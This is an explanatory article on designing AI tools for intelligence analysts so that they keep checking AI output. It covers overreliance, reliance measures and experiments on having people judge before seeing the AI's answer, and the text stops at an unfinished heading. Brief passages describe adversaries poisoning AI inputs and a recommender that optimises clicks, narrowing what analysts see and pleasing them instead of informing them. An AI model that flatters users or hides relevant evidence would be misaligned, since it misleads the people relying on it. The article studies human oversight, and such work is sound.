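# Human-centred AI design for intelligence analysis: interfaces and workflows that keep analysts engaged

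## What intelligence analysts do and how AI assistance can make them passive

Intelligence analysts turn reports about foreign states, groups and events into judgements that a government can act on. Collectors gather the reports from human sources, intercepted communications, satellite images and public material such as news, and analysts work out what they mean. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes decision-makers as delegating their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service, because a minister cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or count its missiles in person.

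Agencies are now building AI into the software that analysts use, so analysts can delegate work to it too. Much of this AI is generative, using large language models that can summarise a cable, propose an explanation or write a paragraph of a report. Whether analysts keep thinking once they have delegated a task depends partly on what the screen shows, in what order, and how much effort it takes to check the output. Human-centred design here means making those choices so that analysts keep working on the evidence instead of simply approving the output.

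### One question, from first reports to finished assessment

In a hypothetical case, a neighbouring state moves six brigades towards the border and announces a spring exercise. The analyst's government wants to know whether this is an exercise or the start of an attack.

Analysts first have to sort through far more reports than anyone can read, a step called triage. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for the US intelligence agencies, compares the traditional way of doing each analytic task with how AI might change it. Traditionally, analysts set up their own searches, filter the results and read what remains. In the AI version, a recommender system learns from those searches, suggests material it ranks as relevant and adjusts as the analyst rates it. This saves a lot of reading, but a recommender that has learned from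 an analyst who focuses on tanks will rank tank movements high and may leave a cable about fresh blood reaching field hospitals on page nine of the results. The analyst could then miss the blood delivery, which is a much better sign of war than another column of tanks.

Triage is even harder when the relevant items are rare. Suppose 10,000 items arrive in a week and ten of them relate to real preparations for an attack. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the rest gives the analyst nine true alerts and about 200 false ones. The National Academies committee said that even a good AI system looking for something rare will probably produce many more false positives than true ones. It left open whether the software should show only the items most likely to matter, and risk omitting a critical one, or show many and leave the analyst to sort them.

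Next come the hypotheses. An analyst working alone may get round to only a few of the questions one could ask about the material. Structured analytic techniques, set procedures that expose an analyst's reasoning to checks, exist partly for this reason. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, including the unwelcome ones, and then the evidence and arguments, including things one would expect to see and does not. These go into a matrix, hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row and asks whether the item fits each hypothesis. If a colleague has passed on the cable about the blood, the matrix might look like this:

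| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Bluff to extract concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks move to the border | fits | fits | fits |
| Fresh blood reaches field hospitals | against | fits | fits |
| The force holds four days' fuel | fits | against | fits |
| State television shows the columns every night | fits | against | fits |

The tanks fit everything, so they have no diagnostic value, however alarming they look on a satellite image. The analyst sets such items aside, reconsiders the hypotheses and tries to disprove each one. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it comes out ahead, which here is the bluff. A count of marks is only a rough guide, so the analyst then asks how far the result hangs on one or two items that might be mistaken, misread or planted. The procedure ends with a report on how likely all the hypotheses are, and a list of future events that would show the judgement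 going wrong. (Whether it makes analysts more accurate is a separate matter, on which trials have since been run.)

Software can now propose the hypotheses and fill in every cell of the matrix in seconds. The National Academies committee instead imagined analyst and machine creating hypotheses together, with the analyst rating them and the machine searching for evidence for and against the highest rated. Much of the matrix's value comes from filling it in, but one completed by software looks the same as one that somebody argued over for an afternoon. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at National Intelligence University, worries about this kind of polished output in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. She argues that generative models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses and that their assessments sound authoritative,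 so analysts may give them too much weight, though she does not measure this effect.

The analyst then has to make a judgement, which involves two kinds of question. How much fuel the brigades hold is a puzzle, because an answer exists and somebody with the right access could find it. Whether the neighbour's president will order an attack is a mystery if the president has not yet decided, because no document, however secret, contains the answer. Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the US National Intelligence Council, popularised this distinction. It matters for AI tools because an analyst can check a machine's answer to a puzzle against a source, but can check its answer to a mystery only by examining the argument for it.

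Analysts also learn late, or never, whether they were right, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day. The outcome may be months away, and a warning can change it. If the government reinforces the border and no attack comes, the analyst who predicted one looks wrong but may have been right. If an analyst gives an attack a 30 per cent chance and it happens, that does not prove the judgement wrong. Only a long run of recorded judgements can show whether events given 30 per cent happen about three times in ten. The other side may also keep its reasons secret for decades. An analyst who relies on an AI tool for mysteries therefore gets little of the experience needed to judge how far to trust it.

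Drafting and review come last. Traditionally, the analyst assembles the sourcing, coordinates the text with colleagues, and revises and defends it as editors push back. In the National Academies version, the analyst selects a working hypothesis and the machine prepares a draft for the analyst to review. When an editor asks for the reasons behind an argument, an analyst who only reviewed the draft may have to reconstruct reasons they would already know if they had written it.

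In the United States the draft has to meet Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies. The standards date from 2007, and the director reapproved them in January 2015 and June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. There are five. As Zulauf, in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, glosses them, analysts must

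- be objective, and aware of their own assumptions and reasoning;
- keep assessments free of any audience's agenda or policy view;
- deliver in time for the reader to act;
- use all available sources of intelligence;
- apply the tradecraft standards.

The nine tradecraft standards cover the credibility of sources, the expression of uncertainty (with a fixed vocabulary for probability), the distinction between information and assumption, the analysis of alternatives, relevance to the reader, logic, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy, and visual presentation.

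AI can help a draft meet many of these standards, which is welcome but can also hide a lack of analysis. ODNI has had a scale for rating finished products against the directive, and *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) criticises it at length. Whatever its other faults, such a scale grades the document, so a text with tidy sourcing and a paragraph on alternatives could score well even if the analyst never weighed the alternatives. Objectivity is the hardest standard to meet this way, because analysts cannot be aware of their own reasoning if they did none. But reviewers see little of that reasoning anyway. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the hypotheses an analyst entertained and the source biases they weighed are not kept with the finished document. It proposes using AI to keep a searchable log of them. Such a log would also let reviewers see whether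 the analyst had done the work, provided that it recorded who did each step.

### Engagement, and the errors that follow when it lapses

Engagement means that analysts work on the evidence themselves by opening sources, forming hypotheses and catching the AI's errors. An analyst can spend all day at the screen and like the software without being engaged.

In the fuel example, suppose the original intercept reported four days' fuel for one brigade out of six, and an AI summary gave that figure for the whole force. The analyst copies the summary into the matrix and marks down the attack hypothesis because of it. Accepting incorrect AI output is called overreliance, and acting on it, as the analyst does here, is called an error of commission.

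The analyst may also miss the cable about the blood if the recommender ranks it low, no colleague mentions it and the analyst never looks further. This is an error of omission, which means missing something because the machine did not flag it. With the blood missing from the matrix and the fuel figure wrong, nothing counts against an exercise and two items count against an attack. With both errors corrected, an exercise and an attack have one item against each, and the bluff still has none. The two small errors make the choice between exercise and attack look nearly settled in favour of an exercise, the more reassuring explanation, when the evidence leaves it open.

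Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, underlies both. According to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, speakers at a 2026 summit raised it as a significant concern, referring to confident AI output that an adversary may have poisoned. The bias is also dangerous when nobody has poisoned the output, as with the fuel summary.

Analysts can also reject AI output that is correct, which is called underreliance. For example, after weeks of false alarms from an image classifier, an analyst might dismiss a correct flag of bridging equipment beside a river. An interface that made analysts suspicious of everything would lead them to accept less incorrect output, but also to reject more that is correct.

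How could anyone tell, from outside, whether an analyst is engaged? Several things are observable:

- which original sources the analyst opened beneath an AI summary, and whether this was before or after accepting it;
- how many hypotheses the analyst added that the AI had not offered;
- how many AI errors the analyst caught, which a tester can measure by planting some;
- how often the analyst accepted AI output when it was right and, as a separate figure, when it was wrong;
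- whether edits to a draft changed a judgement or its stated confidence, or only the wording;
- whether the analyst can explain the judgement with the screen off, and say what evidence would overturn it.

None of these is enough on its own. Research on how people read medical images, which the National Academies committee drew on, distinguishes three ways experts miss something. In a search error, the expert never looks at the relevant item. In a recognition error, the expert looks at it but sees nothing of note. In a decision error, the expert notices it but judges it wrongly. A log of opened sources can reveal only search errors, so an analyst who opened the cable about the blood and skimmed past it would look diligent. The overall rate of agreement with the AI is even weaker evidence, because an analyst should often agree with a system that is often right. Planted errors provide stronger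 evidence, but they require a known right answer, so testers can use them for questions about the fuel but hardly at all for questions about the president's intentions.

Time on task is a poor measure of engagement because too many other things affect it. Machine translation of an intercept saves an hour without reducing how much the analyst thinks about what the intercept means. Alerts can lengthen the working day while adding nothing to the analysis, since the National Academies review of research on interruptions found that someone called away from a complicated task may have to go back several steps to resume it. Measured by time, an analyst who spends forty minutes polishing the prose of a wrong draft would be more engaged than one who takes five minutes to open the intercept and see that it covers one brigade.

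### How far agencies had gone by late 2026

The CIA had put generative AI tools on its top secret systems by April 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported. On 9 April 2026, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans to add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, they would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, and would flag trends for people to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. He also said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

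Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people were involved. Defense One said only that the agency had used AI to generate it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called the report "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) made the strongest claim, as its title suggests. The event's host, SCSP, called it "AI-assisted". The extent of human involvement is not public. None of the four accounts quotes Ellis on whether anyone edited or checked the text, so the claim that no human took part rests on reporters' paraphrase. His assurances about people were more general. In The Decoder's summary, humans would keep making the important decisions, and in the wording of GovExec's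 *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, they would "still be looped into the process" when the coworkers arrived.

The AI-generated report may not have been analytic. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), written by someone who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. No other account confirms this detail. The directorate's reports usually pass on what a source said and leave the assessment to analysts elsewhere. If the attendee is right, generating such a report with AI is a much smaller step than using AI to judge whether the six brigades will attack.

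Outside the CIA, US military intelligence staff in the Indo-Pacific were getting tools such as ChatDIA, a Defense Intelligence Agency system, in as little as three months, according to SCSP.

Later CIA statements took the same position. On 30 June 2026 the director, John Ratcliffe, promised "smart risks" and quick correction rather than waiting for a risk-free technology. He added that only people can decide which path to follow (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). Promises like his and Ellis's settle who decides, but not how much thought goes into the decision. An analyst who approves the wrong fuel figure in ten seconds still complies with them. On 8 September Ellis said that the CIA was already giving officers advanced AI models, MeriTalk reported. He had said that the coworkers would reach every analytic platform within about two years,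 which means by the spring of 2028.

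## Why people stop checking a machine, and when checking helps

An analyst may approve the wrong fuel figure in ten seconds for reasons other than laziness. Researchers have several explanations of why people stop checking a machine, and designers need to know which one applies because the remedies differ.

### Attention, effort and first answers

People may stop checking a machine because other tasks take their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids, and found that complacency sets in when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An analyst with a briefing at noon and two editors waiting for replies will attend to the editors, especially if the summary tool has been right all month. The studies predate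 today's language models, but analysts still have limited attention.

If this is the cause, a banner telling analysts to check AI output carefully should do little, because they didn't choose to skip checking. Building the check into the main task should help more. For instance, the software could require the analyst to highlight the sentence in the intercept that supports the fuel figure before the figure enters the matrix.

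Effort offers a different explanation. People weigh the benefit of thinking hard against its cost, as Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain in a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They report that people accept less wrong advice when a correct answer matters to them, as with an email to their boss, than when little depends on it, as with judging the mood of a tweet. The cost here is the verification cost, the time and effort needed to check an output. Put as a rule, a person checks when

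chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss if it stays > verification cost.

Suppose a missed error causes the analyst two hours of rework, and reading the intercept takes 15 minutes and always reveals the error. If the tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a check saves an average of 24 minutes of rework and is worth doing. At 5 per cent it saves only six minutes, so the analyst sensibly stops checking. But if a link opens the intercept at the right paragraph and cuts the check to one minute, checking is worthwhile until the error rate drops below 1 per cent.

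The loss in this rule is what the analyst expects to lose, which may be far less than what the government would lose. Analysts may never learn whether they were right, so many of their errors have no consequences for them. An analyst who correctly weighs the effort of checking against this loss could therefore still check less than the agency would want. Checks that took less effort would narrow that gap, and so would editors who ask where a figure came from.

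It also matters what the analyst sees first. Someone who starts from a given answer tends to adjust too little away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. An analyst who would have put the chance of attack at 50 per cent might see the AI's 20 per cent, read the same cables and settle on 30. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, a paper on AI that selects reports for intelligence analysts, lists anchoring among the ways that people drift towards what they have been shown. He also notes that researchers have documented confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in intelligence analysis tasks. Easy access to sources is a weaker remedy for this problem, since the analyst opens the intercept already expecting to read "four days". An independent-first workflow, in which analysts record a judgement before seeing the AI's, addresses it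 directly. (People do not always drift towards the machine, though: radiologists in one experiment gave an AI's predictions too little weight when updating their own beliefs.)

These explanations are hard to separate. Recruiters in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua put in less effort when they had a better AI, which fits both the attention and the effort explanations. An independent-first workflow should help whichever explanation is right, because it makes the analyst look at the evidence, leaves little extra work to compare the two answers, and removes the anchor. So should cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and reduced overreliance in an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. A design can therefore work without anyone knowing why, so it is risky to assume it will still work on a busier desk or with a more reliable AI.

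### What agreement is worth

A reader has more confidence in a judgement when the analyst and the AI agree on it, but how much more depends on whether the analyst reached it independently.

Suppose the analyst and the AI are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes/no questions, such as whether the force holds more than a week's fuel. The table compares an analyst who always judges independently with one who copies the AI half the time and judges independently the other half.

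| Out of 1,000 questions | Always independent | Copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| They disagree | 320 | 160 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 94% | 86% |
| AI errors the analyst catches, out of 200 | 160 (80%) | 80 (40%) |

Copying triples the number of errors on which the analyst and the AI agree, and it halves the analyst's chance of catching an AI error. The analyst's accuracy stays at 80 per cent, because the copied answers are as accurate as the ones they replace, so a manager who tracked accuracy would not notice the copying. Agreement with the AI would rise from 68 to 84 per cent, which a manager might see as a good sign.

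Disagreement is also useful because it shows where somebody should go back to the sources. It does not show who is right, since the independent analyst and the AI are each right in half of the 320 cases where they differ. When an analyst copies the AI's answers, half of these warnings are lost.

The 94 per cent is close to a best case, because it assumes that the analyst and the AI make their mistakes independently. If an adversary plants a false intercept and both read it, both may get the answer wrong without either copying the other. Recording a judgement first protects the analyst from the AI's influence, but not from a bad source that they share.

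### When review improves the answer

Usually the AI answers and the analyst reviews. Whether that helps depends on three quantities: the AI's accuracy *a*, the chance *r* that the analyst corrects a wrong output, and the chance *f* that the analyst overturns a right one. The accuracy of the two together is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The first part covers correct outputs that remain correct after review, and the second covers wrong outputs that the analyst corrects. Review helps when the analyst corrects more mistakes than they introduce, which happens when *r*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

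A hypothetical analyst who corrects 40 per cent of an AI's wrong outputs and overturns 5 per cent of its right ones improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 89 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 200 errors. The analyst fixes 80 of them and overturns 40 of the 800 right answers, so accuracy rises to 84 per cent. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the analyst fixes 20 of the 50 errors but overturns about 48 right answers, so accuracy falls to about 92 per cent.

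The analyst is just as careful in the second case, but there are fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to overturn by mistake. When the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, review helps only if the analyst is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. At 99 per cent, the analyst must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

The formula also shows why independent judgement alone is not enough. If the independent analyst in the table always replaced the AI's answer with their own, *r* would be 80 per cent and *f* 20 per cent, and accuracy would stay at 80 per cent. Any gain has to come from what the analyst does after a disagreement, such as opening the intercept and counting the brigades.

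Engagement is therefore a poor goal once the AI is accurate, if it means intervening more. General suspicion raises both *r* and *f*, and with an accurate AI the rise in *f* does more harm than the rise in *r* does good. Analysts need prompts that help them tell right outputs from wrong ones, and they need to spend their effort where the AI is weak. Suppose the 95 per cent system is right 99 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of its questions, mostly puzzles such as fuel, and only 60 per cent of the time on the rest. With the same *r* and *f*, reviewing everything still lowers accuracy to about 92 per cent, but reviewing only the difficult tenth raises it to about 96. This gain depends on knowing which tenth is difficult and on *r* and *f* staying the same on harder questions, though they may well change.

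### What experiments on human–AI teams found

The formula implies that people should improve on an AI's answers when they can tell the good ones from the bad, and make them worse when they cannot. The largest test of this before generative AI became common is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with non-generative AI. It included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

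On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When the human was better alone, the team outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better alone, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

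| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula implies that, to reach 90 per cent on the birds, the participants must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, even if they never overturned a right answer. On the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 5 per cent of the AI's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy cannot explain why review helped with the birds and hurt with the hotel reviews.

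The meta-analysis supports the condition, though it does not measure *r* and *f* directly. A more serious limit for intelligence work is that few of its results came from tasks in which people created open-ended work. About 85 per cent came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That is more like accepting or rejecting a flag on a satellite image than drafting an assessment or coming up with a new hypothesis. The 34 results from open-ended tasks were more encouraging, with teams 0.19 standard deviations ahead of whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

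The overall loss also appears in studies of generative AI, despite early signs that it had disappeared with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties people have in overseeing AI, points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in a much larger synthesis covering only generative AI, which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, the teams fell short of the better performer by 0.35.

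AI agents found and screened the papers in the 2026 synthesis and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents could have missed studies or misread designs. But the new papers hardly overlap with the old ones and their results are in the same direction, so the basic finding does not depend on a few old classifiers.

Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. The 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance, too few to show an effect. The 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better than teams without it, relative both to people alone and to the better of the person or the AI alone. This comparison is exploratory, since the experiments may differ in other ways. But the result is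 plausible, because an analyst who takes the questions about intentions and leaves translation to the machine has fewer chances to replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

The evidence on explanations is less consistent. Showing an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but in the later one it was associated with larger gains over people working without AI.

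### Why engagement still matters when the AI is usually right

If an AI is 95 per cent accurate on some class of questions and human review lowers that accuracy, an agency could reasonably stop reviewing those outputs one by one. There are still reasons to keep analysts engaged that average accuracy does not reflect.

Some errors do much more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues say that in medical diagnosis and bail decisions, it may be worth including people who reduce rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. In the 95 per cent example, review fixed 20 errors and created about 48. It would still be worthwhile if the errors it fixed were, on average, more than about two and a half times as harmful as those it created. A missed attack could easily be that much worse than a false alarm, but an agency would have to show that its reviewers catch the attacks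 the AI misses.

Adversaries are a more serious problem, because they choose where the AI fails. A state that wants to hide its preparations only needs the model to be wrong about one border in one month, and it can plant reports to bring that about. On that question, *a* may then be close to zero however well the model does on benchmarks, and the formula reduces to *r*. The government then depends entirely on the analyst noticing that something is wrong, which is hard for an analyst who has read only the AI's summary of the planted reports.

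For mysteries, such as the president's intentions, nobody knows *a*, and an analyst who did not work through the argument cannot say where it is weak. This also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. When a minister asks why the assessment favours a bluff, somebody has to answer for the reasoning, and an analyst who just approved the text can only repeat it.

A person's *r* can change over time. Analysts who rarely work on raw reporting may gradually get worse at noticing when a summary misrepresents it. Raees and Papangelis name this loss of skill as a risk of overreliance, and say that studies of reliance rarely measure it. An agency could therefore save time on review for several years before a model is deceived and the agency discovers that its analysts can no longer correct it.

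This is an argument for having analysts work through some questions from the evidence, not for having them check everything. The best candidates are questions with high stakes, a risk of deception and no known answer.

### How researchers measure reliance

To use the formula, an agency has to estimate *r* and *f*. On yes/no questions, 1 − *r* is the rate of overreliance and *f* is the rate of underreliance, both of which are standard measures.

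Two common measures are the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither accounts for whether the AI was right. Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

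Even overreliance and underreliance leave out what the person would have concluded alone. If analyst and AI both end up at four days' fuel, the analyst may have been persuaded or may have misread the intercept in the same way. Some researchers therefore record a first answer and look only at the cases where it differed from the AI's:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
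| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly took the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person wrongly kept their own answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly kept their own answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person wrongly took the advice |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top two rows that end in a correct decision, and relative self-reliance is the same share for the bottom two. A good reviewer scores high on both. An analyst who always copies the AI scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

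These measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Answering first is also one of the proposed remedies for overreliance. Much of the laboratory evidence on reliance therefore comes from people who had already thought about the question, and it may understate overreliance among analysts who open the AI's summary first.

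The studies differ from intelligence work in other ways. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most set tasks with a known answer that participants could accept or reject. That design does not suit an AI-drafted paragraph with nine sound sentences and one false one. An analyst who accepts the paragraph relies on the AI rightly nine times and wrongly once, so a tester would have to score each claim separately.

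Another measure, for probabilities, is the weight of advice, which is what fraction of the way people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. An analyst who starts at 50 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 20 per cent and settles on 35 has moved half the way, a weight of 0.5. The measure doesn't require a known answer, so it suits questions about intentions, but it cannot show whether the analyst was right to move.

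### Reports that the analyst never sees

All these measures depend on an output the analyst can inspect. When AI selects which reports to show, the most serious error may be to omit one, such as the cable about fresh blood. If the analyst reviews only what appears on the screen, *r* for that error is zero.

Selection errors can also grow. Recommender systems usually judge relevance from behaviour such as clicks, reading time and ratings. Their engineers call this "engagement", but it doesn't show that an analyst has worked on the evidence. Stray describes how this creates a feedback loop. An analyst who thinks the tanks matter opens reports about tanks, the system ranks similar reports higher, and the analyst sees more evidence that tanks matter. People also tend to click on whatever is near the top of a list, so even an accidental ranking can reinforce itself. If the system learns from all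 its users, one analyst's clicks affect what colleagues see, and a whole office may end up reading the same few reports. Their agreement would then not be independent, much like that of an analyst who copies the AI.

The loop can also affect what the agency collects, because analysts help to decide that. An analyst who has read mostly about tanks may ask for more satellite passes over tank parks and fewer reports from hospitals. Stray compares this with former intelligence officer Paul Pillar's account of reporting on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. In Pillar's view, policymakers kept urging the agencies to look into particular topics, and the resulting volume of reporting made those topics seem a bigger part of the problem than they were. The cause in that case was political pressure, but a recommender could skew collection in a similar way. Even a perfect search of the archive would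 then miss the report about the blood, because nobody would have collected it.

Evidence on how likely this is in practice comes mainly from other fields. Stray cites experiments with music rankings and a range of simulations in which users' reading narrows over time, but he acknowledges that causal evidence from real platforms is scarce, and he offers no measurements from an intelligence agency. The simulations also generally assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen, which is part of what needs proving. The mechanism is plausible enough to test for, but the size of its effect is unknown.

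Stray doubts that giving analysts controls over the recommender would be enough. Few people adjust such controls, and those whose beliefs have already drifted with the selection have no reason to think that anything needs adjusting. He proposes that people regularly rate samples of the system's output for analytic quality, perhaps with a scale like ODNI's, and that developers train the recommender to predict those ratings instead of clicks. The ratings would be a better target, but producing them would take considerable skilled labour. Raters who see only the selected reports would also miss the same omissions as the analyst, so they would need to see some of what the system left out.

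Showing analysts a random sample of the rejected reports can reveal that a recommender is burying a whole category, but it will rarely turn up a single vital cable. In the earlier triage example, the classifier left one relevant item among about 9,800 unread ones. A reader who samples 100 of those has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

A search that starts from a hypothesis has a better chance of finding a relevant cable, however the recommender has ranked it. An analyst who asks what an attack would require before opening the recommended list may think of field hospitals and search directly for blood supplies.

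## Experiments on deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An independent-first workflow changes when the AI's answer appears. Suppose an analyst has to say whether the force at the border holds more than a week's fuel. The software could show its own answer

- at once, beside the intercepts, for the analyst to accept or change;
- after a first judgement, so that the analyst reads the intercepts, records "no, 80 per cent sure", sees the AI's answer and then keeps or revises their own;
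- on demand, when the analyst presses a button;
- after a delay of, say, 30 seconds, whether or not the analyst has formed a view by then.

Delayed and on-demand advice give the analyst a chance to think first but don't require it. Only the independent-first version records what the analyst thought before seeing the AI's answer.

### Four timings compared

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all four on 199 US adults recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The researchers simulated the AI, scripting its answers so that on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient.

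Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different set-up in each block. Some worked without AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation and in one version a confidence figure. The rest saw the suggestion and explanation after a first answer, on request or after a 30-second wait, and the researchers analysed these three designs together as cognitive forcing functions. The results for picking the ingredient were:

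| | No AI | AI at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | n/a | 64% | 48% |

On the questions the AI got wrong, about half of the people working without AI found the right ingredient, but hardly anyone who saw the AI's answer immediately did. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that loss.

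The forcing designs did not raise accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people in these designs picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for those who saw the answer at once. They caught more errors but seem to have rejected more good advice too. The gain when the AI was wrong was also smaller on the full task, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient. Correct full answers rose only from 3 to 9 per cent, and the fall in overreliance, from 30 to 26 per cent, could be due to chance.

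The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, while the average differences in trust and liking were small enough to be due to chance. But the less people liked and trusted a system, the better they tended to do when its AI was wrong. An agency that chose an interface by surveying its users could easily pick the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

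Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants by need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in need for cognition. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so the unequal benefit appeared only in the harder, two-part decision. People high in need for cognition also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones. If analysts resemble this group, they may be the people who benefit most from forcing designs but also complain most about them.

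### Predicting first, then seeing the advice

In an earlier experiment, people estimated probabilities, as intelligence analysts often do. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 people how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be rearrested before it, and 732 people how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real cases with known outcomes. The advice came from a statistical model that the researchers had trained on past cases.

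Each prediction scored 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A prediction of 70 per cent scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Advice at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Predicting first: the first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Predicting first: the final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
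| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting advice, and the results were best when people made their own prediction before seeing it. The improvement over showing the advice immediately was tiny, at 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations.

More surprisingly, people's first predictions, made without seeing the model's advice on that case, scored almost as well as predictions by people who had the advice. Green and Chen think that seeing the model's answers to earlier cases had trained them. An agency would welcome that training, but it makes the first judgement less independent. An analyst who has learned from an AI for a year may also have picked up its blind spots, in which case agreement between them is weaker evidence than in the earlier calculation.

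Deciding first did not help people judge the model's accuracy. In both settings, among participants who predicted first, the model had tended to do worse for those who rated it most accurate.

Predicting first may have made people more even-handed. When people saw the advice at once, a model score above what people alone predicted raised their estimates much more for black defendants than for white ones. This gap was far smaller among people who predicted first. Part of the difference could be due to how it was measured, because Green and Chen compared people who predicted first with their own initial answers, and everyone else with the average of people who had no advice. But the racial gap also shrank on a simpler measure, how far final answers were from the model's, falling from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

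### Do people defend their first answer?

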